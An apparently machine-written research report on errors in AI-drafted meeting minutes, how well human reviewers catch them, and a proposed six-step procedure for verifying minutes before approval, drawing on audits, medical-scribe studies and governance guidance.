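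Supply Ontario knew about these errors and approved the vendors anyway, because accuracy hardly affected the vendors' scores. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, about 4%, while having a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Vendors needed 371 points overall and no minimum score for accuracy, so a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed.

105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision is made. Official guidance tells doctors to do this, but the auditor found that the software didn't require them to confirm their review. She recommended making vendors add that step. It would create a record that someone had accepted responsibility for the note, though a doctor could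 still confirm without reading it carefully.

### Incidents that became public

The Ontario audit also reports that in September 2024, a former hospital staff member's unapproved AI transcription tool recorded a meeting where people discussed patients' personal information, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The incident was a privacy breach, and the auditor doesn't suggest that the notes were wrong. But if they had misstated a decision, the error would have reached every recipient before anyone could correct it.

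Neither the Minute report nor the Copilot evaluation describes a group approving AI-drafted minutes that misstated a decision. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because neither evaluation set out to find them. Secretaries usually correct the errors they catch without leaving a record of them, and any errors they and the group miss become part of the official minutes. The public is most likely to learn of a misstated decision if someone relies on it and someone else objects, perhaps years later. By then the recording may no longer exist, and it may be impossible to tell whether the software, the secretary or the group's own confusion caused the error.

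Organisations could learn much more by logging the errors they catch. The false report of suicidal ideation never reached an official system, and it is known only because a researcher asked. A council could keep each AI draft alongside the approved minutes and compare them every few months to see whether the same kind of mistake recurs.

### Why evaluations measure time instead of accuracy

Many public bodies buy these tools because they are short of staff, so they first want to know whether the tools save work. Bruff said this gives local authorities a reason to focus their evaluations on efficiency. Some authorities in the Ada Lovelace study had done much deeper evaluations, which included people with experience of care, but others wanted to and couldn't afford it. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute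 as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

Time and satisfaction are also much easier to measure than errors. An evaluator can ask users roughly how long a task took and how they felt about the result. To count errors, someone has to establish what happened at the meeting, which may mean listening to a confidential recording for an hour and then agreeing on whether "we're going with Northgate" was a decision.

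Parker writes that some specialist providers commit to running a pilot and evaluation jointly with every authority that uses their tool. This is better than no evaluation, but the provider has an interest in the result. She also notes that buyers lack detailed information on how tools compare for accuracy or bias.

Measuring only the time saved can make careless checking look better than careful checking. Suppose two secretaries each need 90 minutes to write up a meeting by hand. One skims the AI draft for five minutes and sends it out, saving 85 minutes. The other spends an hour comparing the draft with the recording and removes a decision the group never made, saving 30 minutes.

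It is reasonable to measure time savings first, because there is little point in auditing a tool that saves no time. But those savings don't show that the minutes are good enough to approve.

### What a fidelity audit would need

A fidelity audit would compare minutes with the meetings they describe and count the errors that misstate what the group decided. The organisation would have to choose the meetings at random, or at least include some with contested discussions, some with poor sound and some that ended without a decision. If secretaries volunteer their own meetings, they may leave out the ones where the software did badly.

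For each meeting, auditors would need the recording, the unedited AI draft and the approved minutes. Comparing the draft with the recording shows what the software got wrong. Comparing the approved minutes with the recording shows which errors survived editing and whether the editor added any. The organisation would need the participants' agreement to keep recordings until the audit was finished, or would have to send an observer to meetings it couldn't record.

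Two people should then list the decisions, conditions, action items and recorded objections before seeing the draft, because otherwise they may look for evidence that the draft is right. Where they disagree, they could ask the participants. The published audit should include separate counts of invented decisions, lost conditions and wrongly assigned tasks, the number of sets of minutes with at least one such error, and the instructions the auditors followed.

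A test of the software should also include some minutes written by people without AI. Parker points out that AI records may be as good as, or better than, an overstretched social worker's notes. A 10% error rate would be a reason to abandon the software if secretaries had a rate of 2%, but not if they had a rate of 15%.

The number of meetings matters most when the auditors find nothing wrong. If they check *n* randomly chosen sets of minutes and none contains an invented decision, the highest true rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with that result (at 95% confidence) comes from:

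(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Sets of minutes checked, with no invented decision found | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 80 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the auditors would have noticed every invented decision. A board that checks ten drafts and finds them all correct has learned fairly little about how often the tool invents decisions. The ten Cambridge committees together hold 40 to 80 meetings a year, so a year of their minutes could show whether invented decisions were common, but not that they were very rare.

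## How well do people write minutes, and do they catch errors in AI drafts?

People who take minutes of the same meeting can disagree about what the group decided, so human-written minutes are an inconsistent standard for judging software. People also miss many errors when they review AI drafts. Most of the evidence on reviewing comes from medicine, where clinicians check notes and messages that software has drafted.

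### Several accounts of one meeting

The project meetings used in AutoMin come from a collection of 120 English and 59 Czech meetings, which Nedoluzhko, Singh and colleagues (2022) describe in *ELITR Minuting Corpus*. Several people often minuted the same meeting independently. The researchers gave the people they hired some examples and general advice, such as to be concise and to cover decisions, but deliberately set no precise rules. Some of the minutes had fewer than 50 words, and a few had thousands.

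The paper prints two people's minutes of the same part of a meeting:

| Topic | First minute-taker | Second minute-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | "agreement on the pre-recorded presentation" of one paper | Papers and presentations "can be pre-recorded" |
| Postponed review | People are voting on a new date, and it is "possible to decide already now" | The group still has to "figure out the date" |
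| Extending the project | "2 or 3 months probably", with a vote by the middle of next week | Everybody agreed to enter a preferred number of months in a table by then |

The first person wrote that the group had agreed to pre-record a presentation, while the second wrote only that it "can be" pre-recorded. The paper leaves out parts of the transcript, so a reader can't tell who was right. Both were native Czech speakers writing in English, so "can be" may just be loose wording. But the two versions would give someone who missed the meeting different ideas of what the group had decided.

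Nedoluzhko and colleagues tested whether experts agree about the quality of minutes, though they don't give a figure for how often minute-takers agree with each other. For each of three meetings, 8 to 11 people each wrote minutes, which five experts then scored. The experts rated 24 of the 26 sets as acceptable, and all five chose the same minutes as the best. Their complaints about the others included missing information and misunderstandings of what people had said. The scoring criteria were informal, and the researchers left a proper measurement of agreement for later work.

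For all three meetings, the best minutes came from the hired minute-takers. Minutes by people who had attended were either too short or full of unnecessary detail. But the hired minute-takers had usually corrected the meeting's transcript first, so the comparison doesn't show that outsiders are better at the job. Correcting the transcript took about four times as long as the meeting itself, which is more time than most secretaries have. Some participants had also written their minutes before the meeting, as Shinde and colleagues note, and some "minutes" were updated agendas.

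The hired minute-takers had nothing to gain from favouring one side, but a secretary who works for the chair might benefit from doing so. Nobody seems to have measured how often people slant minutes deliberately, which would be hard because leaving out a remark is usually legitimate. If the co-operative's secretary omits Lena's objection to the boiler, she may be following Robert's Rules or protecting the chair, and the minutes will look the same either way. Using software doesn't remove this problem, because the person who writes its instructions or edits its draft may be loyal to the chair.

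### Clinicians' notes compared with AI notes

The largest direct comparison between people and software comes from medicine. Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of five simulated primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses. According to NEJM Clinician, each visit had three human-written notes, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. Some recordings were harder to follow because of accents (two visits), background noise (one) or face masks (one).

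UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five cases. The AI notes did worse on accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and organisation. The medical reference service epocrates gives average scores for three of the cases. The table also includes two smaller or less independent comparisons.

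| Comparison | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, back pain with background noise (out of 50) | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Reddy and colleagues, chest pain (out of 50) | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Reddy and colleagues, heart failure (out of 50) | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| Outpatient trial, 18 pairs of notes (out of 40) | 34.6 | 37.1 |
| Vendor's study, notes with unsupported content | 20% | 31% |

By contrast, in the outpatient trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology in an outpatient context*, AI notes of real appointments scored higher overall than the clinicians' own, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised. They were slightly less accurate, at 4.67 out of 5 compared with 4.83. The results may differ because Reddy and colleagues' clinicians wrote their notes for a study, probably with more care than a clinician would take at the end of a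 busy clinic. The outpatient trial was also very small.

Both studies used versions of the PDQI-9 rating scale, which can be unreliable. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, two people used this scale to rate each of 220 emergency-department notes, and their scores correlated at only 0.07. Averaging six raters' scores, as Reddy and colleagues did, reduces this problem. A gap of 23 points is too large to dismiss, but the gaps of 6 or 7 points are less certain.

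The last row comes from Palm and colleagues (2025), a study that Fox and colleagues describe as a vendor's evaluation of its own product. The result suggests that doctors also write things the consultation doesn't support, though Fox and colleagues point out that a fifth of doctors' notes may have failed the test partly because it was strict.

Nobody seems to have run a similar comparison on minutes. AutoMin scores software against human-written minutes but doesn't check the human ones for errors. A secretary who was in the room is probably less likely than software to get wrong whether the group decided something, but this is a guess based on medical notes, which rarely record group decisions.

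### How many errors reviewers catch

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, with errors in some of the drafts, and recorded what the doctors sent. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. They sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, according to a summary by epocrates. Still, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

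Together these figures imply that in roughly a quarter of cases, the doctor edited a faulty draft without fixing the error. The same could easily happen with minutes. A secretary might change "Northgate's quote" to "the quote from Northgate" but leave "The board approved" in place, and the edit history would look like evidence of a careful check.

The experiment was small. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal with the errors properly, so the whole group was probably about 20. Also, a secretary has usually taken part in the meeting being recorded, but the doctors hadn't taken part in a conversation that the draft was supposed to record.

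Human review can catch most of the serious errors in a draft. *For the record* (2026), a review of research on AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to spot than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely, while a language model's false statement usually reads as smoothly as the true ones around it.

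Doctors who use AI scribes say they often find mistakes. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 British GPs who used these tools said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. Their correcting habits varied as widely as those of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, with 41% correcting nearly all of the documentation and 16% correcting a tenth of it or less. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, but the GPs could report only the errors they noticed. More than a third (38%) said the tools make more mistakes when several patients or carers are in the room, which is the situation closest to a meeting.

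A human check can also find far fewer errors than an automatic one. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study of 385 consultations, by Bergman and colleagues (2026), in which an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may not have missed three quarters of the errors, because the vendor deliberately used two methods with different sensitivity, and some of the automatic reviewer's findings may have been trivial. But an organisation that relies on staff to report errors could record an error rate several times lower than one that searches for them.

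### Confidence in the software

People probably miss errors partly because they trust the software too much to look for them. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. They asked each person for three real examples and whether they had thought critically about the task. Participants said they had in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

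People were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely to when they were more confident in their own. Participants' reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, a belief that checking wasn't part of their job, and not knowing enough about the subject to improve the answer. A secretary minuting a technical discussion may have all three reasons.

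Of the 319 participants, 114 said they compared the output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and one who had asked for a summary said they checked that it was "properly taking all info into account". Someone checking minutes may have no outside source except the recording and other people's memories.

People in the survey may not remember accurately how hard they thought. The results also show only a correlation, so confidence in AI may not be what made people think less. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an output unedited may have considered it carefully first. The 59% covers all kinds of work, including writing code and making images, so the share of minutes that people check may be different.

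### Why omissions are harder to notice

People, like automatic judges, have trouble noticing omissions because the draft contains no text to question. A board member who reads the boiler draft the next morning would have to recall the discussion to notice that Lena's objection is missing. *For the record* similarly explains why clinicians find omissions hard to identify.

Lena is the person most likely to notice that her objection is missing, because people tend to look for their own contributions. If she doesn't read the draft, or assumes the secretary left the objection out on purpose, the others may never think of it. All five members, however, would have reason to question a false statement about the whole board.

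People catch some omissions when asked to assess a draft. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026) in which doctors evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Accidental omission was the most common concern and affected 18% of the notes. The doctors had taken part in the consultations, and nobody knows how many omissions they overlooked.

### What happens when software takes the notes

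Reviewers can notice an omission only if they remember the meeting, and automatic notes may weaken that memory. The best evidence comes from an experiment with lectures. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), 30 University of Michigan students who had said they found note-taking difficult watched three videos of about nine minutes each.

Each student used three versions of a note-taking program, in varying order. One supplied structured notes every minute or two, another a short summary about every 15 seconds, and the third only a transcript. With all three, students could type their own notes or drag the software's text into them. After each video, they took a test from memory, then revised their answers using their notes.

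| What the software supplied | Average score from memory | Average score using notes | Inserted AI items that students edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured notes | 10.3 | 12.1 | 8% |
| Short summaries | 13.9 | 15.3 | 40% |
| Transcript only | 11.9 | 13.3 | 26% |

When tested from memory, students scored 3.6 points lower with the structured notes than with the short summaries. The difference was more than one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment like this. Students still did worst with the structured notes when they could consult them. One student expected the notes to help but couldn't remember where anything was, and another admitted to "zoning out" during the lecture.

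The students didn't seem to notice the effect. They liked the structured notes best and gave them the highest rating for improving their understanding, 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the summaries and 4.2 for the transcript. Board members who read a well-organised draft could similarly think they remember the meeting better than they do.

Every version in the experiment included some AI help, so the results don't show that AI notes are worse than no AI. Students could ignore the help, and with the structured notes ten of them relied entirely on their own typing. The researchers had made sure that the AI notes were accurate, which left little to correct, so the low editing rate isn't evidence of careless checking. Unlike students at a lecture, people in a meeting speak, argue and have a stake in the result, which probably helps them remember.

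### Could a draft change what people remember?

A fluent but inaccurate draft might fail to remind people of what happened and also change what they remember. If members read "The board approved Northgate's quote" the next morning, some may come to remember an approval that never happened, especially if they weren't paying close attention when the chair spoke. They would then confirm the error in good faith when the board adopts the minutes.

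The idea that AI-drafted minutes change participants' memories is a conjecture that no experiment seems to have tested. Lee and colleagues describe the evidence for the broader claim that relying on technology harms memory ("digital amnesia") as largely inconclusive. Human-written minutes could also change participants' memories. A simple test would be to ask people what their group had decided, show half of them a draft with a false decision in it, and ask everyone again a week later.

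### What a note-taker adds

A person taking notes has to decide during the meeting what the group has agreed. When a board's chair says "Sounds like we're going with Northgate, then", the secretary may ask, "Is that a decision?" The board would then have to vote or admit that the question was still open. A program that drafts the minutes afterwards can flag the ambiguity only after people have left. Nobody seems to have counted how often secretaries interrupt to check, and a timid one may never do it.

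Editing AI drafts instead of writing minutes may also make people worse at catching errors. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's argument that automating routine work leaves people out of practice when they have to handle the exceptions. A secretary who only edits drafts will get less practice at recognizing when a discussion becomes a decision, a skill she needs to spot errors in a draft.

Taking notes yourself doesn't always help your memory or the meeting, however. Lee and colleagues review research that found that writing summaries can strengthen memory, but that people often write them passively and may remember no more than if they had reread the text. Nedoluzhko and colleagues add that taking minutes distracts people from the discussion. On a five-member board with no separate secretary, the member taking notes therefore has less attention for deciding whether to buy the boiler.

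## How should participants verify minutes before they become the record?

In the traditional procedure, the secretary circulates draft minutes, members propose corrections, and the body approves the result. A group can keep this procedure for AI-drafted minutes, but it needs to specify more exactly who checks what and when, because people who review AI drafts often miss errors.

### The established procedure

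Under Robert's Rules, the group reviews the secretary's draft at a later meeting, usually the next one. The secretary reads it aloud, or the chair notes that members already have it. The chair then asks, "Are there any corrections to the minutes?" Members often accept corrections by unanimous consent, according to *Questions & Answers*, a column in National Parliamentarian, an American magazine on meeting procedure. If anyone objects to a correction, the group handles it like an amendment to a motion. When there are no more corrections, the chair declares the minutes approved.

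In a summary of changes to the manual's twelfth edition, Robert's Rules of Order (2020) explains that "a vote is never properly taken on approval of the minutes", so members can't vote against approval. A member who thinks the minutes are wrong has to propose different wording, or move to postpone the approval or refer the draft to a committee. The rule makes sense for a factual record, since a "no" vote wouldn't help the secretary fix anything, but it is harder on a member who remembers that something is missing without remembering what.

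A group that won't meet again for a long time, such as an annual convention, can authorize a special committee or its executive board to approve the minutes, according to Dummies, a publisher of beginners' guides.

The secretary makes corrections in the draft if they come before approval, and the minutes of the approving meeting record only that the group approved the draft "as corrected". Changing minutes after approval takes a formal motion, Amend Something Previously Adopted. According to Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the exact wording of that motion goes into the minutes of the meeting that considers it. The secretary leaves the original text unchanged but may add a note in the margin. Later readers can therefore trace corrections made after approval, but they can trace earlier ones only if someone has kept the draft.

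In councils in England and Wales, the person presiding normally signs the minutes at the next meeting, although the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council's standing orders allow signing at a different meeting. If the council keeps its minutes on loose leaves, it must number them consecutively, and the person presiding must initial each one. The initials make it harder to swap a page, but they don't show that what the page says is true. The paragraph of the Act that sets these rules doesn't require the council to circulate a draft before the minutes are signed.

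India's rules for company board meetings held by video come closer to a real verification procedure. The Ministry of Corporate Affairs' *Companies (Meetings of Board and its Powers) Rules, 2014* require the chair to announce a summary of the decision at the end of each agenda item and to name any directors who dissented. The company must send the draft minutes to all directors within 15 days. Each director who attended then has seven days, or another reasonable period set by the board, to confirm the draft or comment on its accuracy in writing. Participants must also identify themselves before speaking, and if the connection garbles a director's statement, the chair or secretary must ask the director to repeat it. The ministry wrote these rules for video calls, not AI, but identifying speakers and repeating garbled statements should also reduce misattribution and misheard words in AI-generated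 minutes.

### What the guidance on AI minutes recommends

The Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries in the UK and Ireland, published *Digital Boardroom Governance* in November 2026. The guidance raises the question of which record is authoritative if the recording, the transcript and the approved minutes differ. *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, draws on this guidance and recommends a written policy that makes the approved minutes the formal record and treats AI transcripts and summaries as temporary aids. It advises secretaries to check for omissions, misattributions and lost context as well as inaccuracies, and to verify any AI-generated list of action items before relying on it.

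The Australian Institute of Company Directors also accepts AI as an aid, but advises the company secretary to keep taking notes even when software is recording. It warns that software given both a transcript and the board papers may follow management's recommendation in the papers and underplay the directors' challenges to it. A reviewer who reads only the papers and the draft might then take their agreement as evidence that the draft is accurate.

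Some advisers are much more cautious. Another law firm, MinterEllison, argues in *AICD and Governance Institute*, its response to the Australian statement, that the key question is whether boards "should" use AI for minutes, not whether they "can". Amy Dufrane, who runs a body that certifies human-resources staff, thinks companies shouldn't use AI notetakers at all, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026).

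Members can see a draft too early or too late. Clifford Chance and the Australian institute both advise against letting the software send its output to everyone automatically. Clifford Chance explains that if a board is still considering options for its workforce and the AI records a decision, this could prematurely trigger a duty to consult employee representatives, and in many countries failing to consult carries civil or criminal penalties. But if the secretary takes three weeks to tidy the draft, members will have forgotten much of what they need to check it. A secretary who reviews the draft and sends it out within a day or two largely avoids both problems.

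Clifford Chance, White & Case and the Australian institute all insist on human review, but none gives a figure for how many errors it catches.

### A procedure in six steps

The procedure below combines these rules with the research on how errors arise and why reviewers miss them. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | What happens | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-out | After each agenda item, the chair reads the decision aloud, with its conditions, and asks whether anyone disagrees with the wording | Judgment, with a legal precedent in India |
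| 2. Decision list | The draft gives each decision's exact wording, conditions, votes and objections, and a link to the recording | Evidence from related tasks for allowing "no decision"; judgment for the rest |
| 3. Memory first | Before opening the draft, members write down what they think the group decided | Judgment, with indirect evidence about memory |
| 4. Personal check | Members check what the draft attributes to them and look for what is missing | Judgment; evidence shows only that ordinary review misses a lot |
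| 5. One owner | A named person collects corrections, checks them against the recording and sends out a revised draft | Judgment |
| 6. Approval | The body settles any disputed corrections and approves the minutes | Established procedure and, for some bodies, law |

The read-out is probably the most valuable step because it can prevent an error while everyone is still in the room. A chair who has to read out a decision can't leave it at "Sounds like we're going with Northgate, then." The read-out may also expose some of the unvoiced disagreements that Liu and colleagues found in working meetings, although a chair asking "Is that right?" will uncover fewer than a questionnaire that people answer separately. The read-out works better after each item than at the end of the meeting, when some members have left and the others want to leave. It would also help if the chair read the wording the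 secretary had just typed, so that the group agreed to the sentence that would appear in the minutes.

The decision list must allow "no decision" as an entry. Barali and Paudel's experiments suggest that software required to fill a list will often add false entries. Each entry's link to the recording should cover the whole discussion, from the first proposal to the result. If it leads only to the sentence the software treated as the decision, a member might hear the chair say "we're going with Northgate" and conclude that the draft is correct without hearing the rest of the discussion.

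Before reading the draft, each member can take a couple of minutes to write down the decisions from memory, which gives them something to compare it with. If they read the draft first, they can only judge whether it seems right, and a fluent draft usually does. The secretary's own notes and the recording are still necessary, because memory alone may be unreliable. Students in a lecture experiment by Chen and colleagues remembered less when software supplied organised notes.

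In the personal check, anyone with an action item should confirm that they accepted it and that the deadline is right. Participants should also check that the minutes include any condition they attached to a decision, any vote they cast against one, and anything they asked the group to note.

If the group is large enough, someone other than the chair should be responsible for corrections, because the draft's errors often involve the chair's own remarks. This person can correct a misheard name without consulting anyone. If members disagree about whether the group made a decision, though, this person should ask the group instead of choosing the version that sounds better.

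### The boiler minutes

A read-out would probably have prevented the false approval at the co-operative's first discussion of the boiler. If the chair had said "The board accepts Northgate's quote. Is that right?", Priya would have repeated her condition and Lena her objection. The chair would then have had to hold a vote or announce that the question was still open.

Suppose the chair forgot, and the software produced its usual draft: "The board approved Northgate's quote. Tom will sign the contract by Friday." The decision list has a space for the vote, so the secretary checks the recording, finds no vote, and changes the entry to "No decision". If she misses the error, Tom should notice a task he never accepted, Priya should notice that her condition is missing, and Lena should look for her objection. Any of them could ask the secretary to check the recording.

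At the next meeting, the chair might sincerely remember an agreement and object to the correction. The board would then vote on the correction, and a majority could keep the false approval in the minutes. The co-operative would have signed evidence of a decision the board had not made. If most members now want Northgate, they should correct the old minutes and then move to accept the quote. This takes slightly longer but gives the co-operative a decision it can rely on.

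When the board does vote, a month after the first discussion, the entry in the decision list might read:

> Decision: The board accepts Northgate's quote if the asbestos survey is clean. The approval lapses on 31 March.
>
> Vote: Four in favour, one against (Lena).
>
> Action items: None.
>
> Recording: 41:10 to 46:35, from the motion to the result.

When the chair reads this aloud, someone may ask what "clean" means. The group can settle that much more easily before the meeting ends than after the surveyor's report arrives.

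### Why a small error rate is still a problem

Suppose a meeting makes eight decisions, and the draft has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate. The chance that at least one decision is wrong is:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Software that gets 95% of decisions right would still make at least one error in the minutes of about one meeting in three. If errors cluster in certain meetings, perhaps because of bad sound, fewer sets of minutes will contain errors, but those that do will tend to contain several.

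A weak review doesn't help much. The doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught about a third of the faulty drafts. If a secretary caught a third of the wrong decisions, the error rate per decision would fall from 5% to 3.3%, and the chance of at least one error in the minutes would fall from 34% to 24%. To get that chance below 5%, the secretary would have to catch about 87% of the errors.

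Having the whole board read the draft will catch more errors than a single reader would only if the readers miss different errors. The table compares two made-up cases in which a single reader misses two thirds of the errors. In the middle column, each reader misses errors independently of the others. In the last column, half of the errors are omissions that no reader notices, and each reader independently misses a third of the rest.

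| Number of readers | Errors that all of them miss, if their misses are independent | Errors that all of them miss, if half are omissions nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 5 | 13% | 50% |
| 10 | 2% | 50% |

If each reader independently catches a third of the errors, the share missed after *n* readers is (2/3)ⁿ. If half the errors are undetectable to every reader, and each reader independently catches two-thirds of the rest, the share missed is 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/3)ⁿ, which never falls below a half. The true share for minutes is unknown but probably lies between the two, because everyone reads the same draft and omissions are hard for any of them to spot.

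A board will therefore gain more by giving its five members different things to check than by asking them all to "look over the minutes". One could compare the draft with her own notes, another could listen to the recording of the most contested item before reading the draft's account of it, and everyone could do the personal check.

### How long to keep the recording

Several of these checks depend on having a recording, but many lawyers would like to delete recordings as soon as possible. In the UK and the EU, people can ask for their personal data, which may include what an AI transcript records about them. Litigants may also have to disclose transcripts, which the other side could use to contradict the minutes. The Australian institute warns that people could take parts of a retained recording out of context, and that recording may make discussion less frank.

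The usual compromise is to delete the AI material once the board has approved the minutes. Clifford Chance and Mondaq's *Governance Minutes and the Rise of AI* both recommend this. Bennett Jones' *AI Notetaking in the Boardroom* advises boards to treat an AI transcript like a director's private notes, which directors should destroy after approval. Some Cambridge committees delete recordings when staff finalise the notes. The version of India's rules in ICAI's *Meetings of Board Through Video Conferencing or Other Audio Visual Means* instead requires companies to keep recordings of video board meetings at least until they have completed that year's audit.

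Keeping the recording until participants approve the minutes seems right for most groups. Without it, they have to settle disputes by deciding whose memory to trust, and that will often be the chair's. After approval, the recording is less useful but still risky to keep. Deleting it does mean that a member who discovers an error a year later will have less evidence for a correction.

Automatic deletion can easily erase a recording before the minutes are approved. Clifford Chance recommends short retention periods by default, but if a tool deletes recordings after 30 days and the board meets every three months, the recording will be gone about two months before the board approves the minutes. The board could keep each recording until it approves the minutes, or have a committee approve them sooner.

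Groups can also keep less than the full recording. Clifford Chance points out that full video captures people's reactions and homes, and that a transcript may be enough for preparing minutes. But participants can't detect speech recognition errors from the transcript alone, so audio is a better compromise for verifying the minutes. A different version of the Indian rules, in a circular on Tax Management India, required companies to preserve only the part of the video in which the chair summarised the decisions and named who had assented or dissented. A short clip like this reveals little of the debate but shows what the chair announced in front of everyone. It wouldn't show that the chair had forgotten a condition unless someone spoke up.

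A company that expects litigation has to suspend these deletion schedules for anything potentially relevant, including AI drafts. A deletion policy also covers only the copies the group knows about, and ABC News notes that participants sometimes run their own notetaking devices without telling anyone.

### Does silence count as agreement?

Both Robert's Rules and the Indian rules treat silence as approval of minutes. Under Robert's Rules, the chair declares the minutes approved if nobody offers a correction. The Indian rules presume that a director who doesn't comment in time has approved them. This is practical because otherwise one member who never responds could leave a board without approved minutes.

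But silence doesn't show that anyone has read the draft. If Tom is on holiday when the boiler minutes arrive, his silence would appear to confirm both the approval and his promise to sign. The Australian institute expects every director to review the minutes actively. It did little to help the James Hardie directors to say later that they hadn't looked closely.

A reasonable compromise is to treat silence as approval of routine entries but require a reply for entries that commit someone to something. Anyone assigned an action item would have to confirm it, and the draft would list it as unconfirmed until they did. Anyone who attached a condition to a motion or voted against it would also have to confirm that entry. This adds a few short emails per meeting. No study seems to have tested whether requiring a reply makes people check more carefully, and some will probably confirm without reading.

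### Members who were absent or can't safely object

National Parliamentarian confirms that Robert's Rules allow a member who missed the meeting to help correct and approve its minutes. Absent members can't check the draft against memory, but they can still ask useful questions. One of them may be the only person who reads "The board approved Northgate's quote" and asks what the vote was.

A junior member who attended may know what is wrong with the minutes but be afraid to say so. If Lena worked for the chair's company, correcting the chair's version in front of the board could hurt her at work. She should be able to send her correction privately to the person responsible for corrections, who can check the recording and change the draft without naming her. Under Robert's Rules, another member could also offer the correction at the meeting. On a five-member board, everyone may still guess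 who asked, particularly when the correction restores her own objection, so it helps more if the person responsible checks every contested item without waiting for a complaint.

People whose speech the software often gets wrong may have to ask for corrections month after month, and many would eventually give up or start to feel like a nuisance. The owner could spare them this by listening to the recording for every passage where the transcript is garbled or the speaker is unknown, whoever was talking.

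Staff, tenants and other guests may have no formal role in approving a board's minutes. The board can still ask them to check the passages about themselves, provided it keeps the rest of the minutes confidential.

### When to leave the software off

Most advice against using AI concerns confidentiality. Clifford Chance suggests that boards consider restricting AI, or requiring extra approval for it, for items such as mergers, security breaches, whistleblowing, disciplinary matters and senior appointments. It also advises company secretaries to consider turning AI off when legal advice is on the agenda. *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes* (Philip-Katyal, 2026) advises directors to disable every AI-enabled device or remove it from the room during legal discussions. ABC News reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a defendant to give prosecutors documents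 he had created for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Anthropic's Claude. The case didn't involve meeting notes, but it shows why lawyers are nervous about AI.

Freshfields' *GenAI and board minute-taking* (2024) suggests running the software on a system the supplier can't access, as an alternative to a ban. This protects confidential material, but if it requires a small model, the drafts may cover the middle of a discussion poorly.

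Switching the software off for one item also leaves a gap in the transcript. The secretary has to minute that item by hand, and someone has to remember to switch the software back on afterwards. The secretary then has to make sure the draft contains no guesses about what was said during the gap.

Groups have reasons besides confidentiality to leave the software off. The Australian institute thinks AI may not suit meetings with long, complex or nuanced discussions. A group should also avoid it if nobody who attended has time to check the draft, or if members usually decide by nodding. A small board that follows Robert's Rules may gain little from it anyway. If the secretary types each decision and the chair reads it aloud before moving on, the minutes are nearly finished when the meeting ends.
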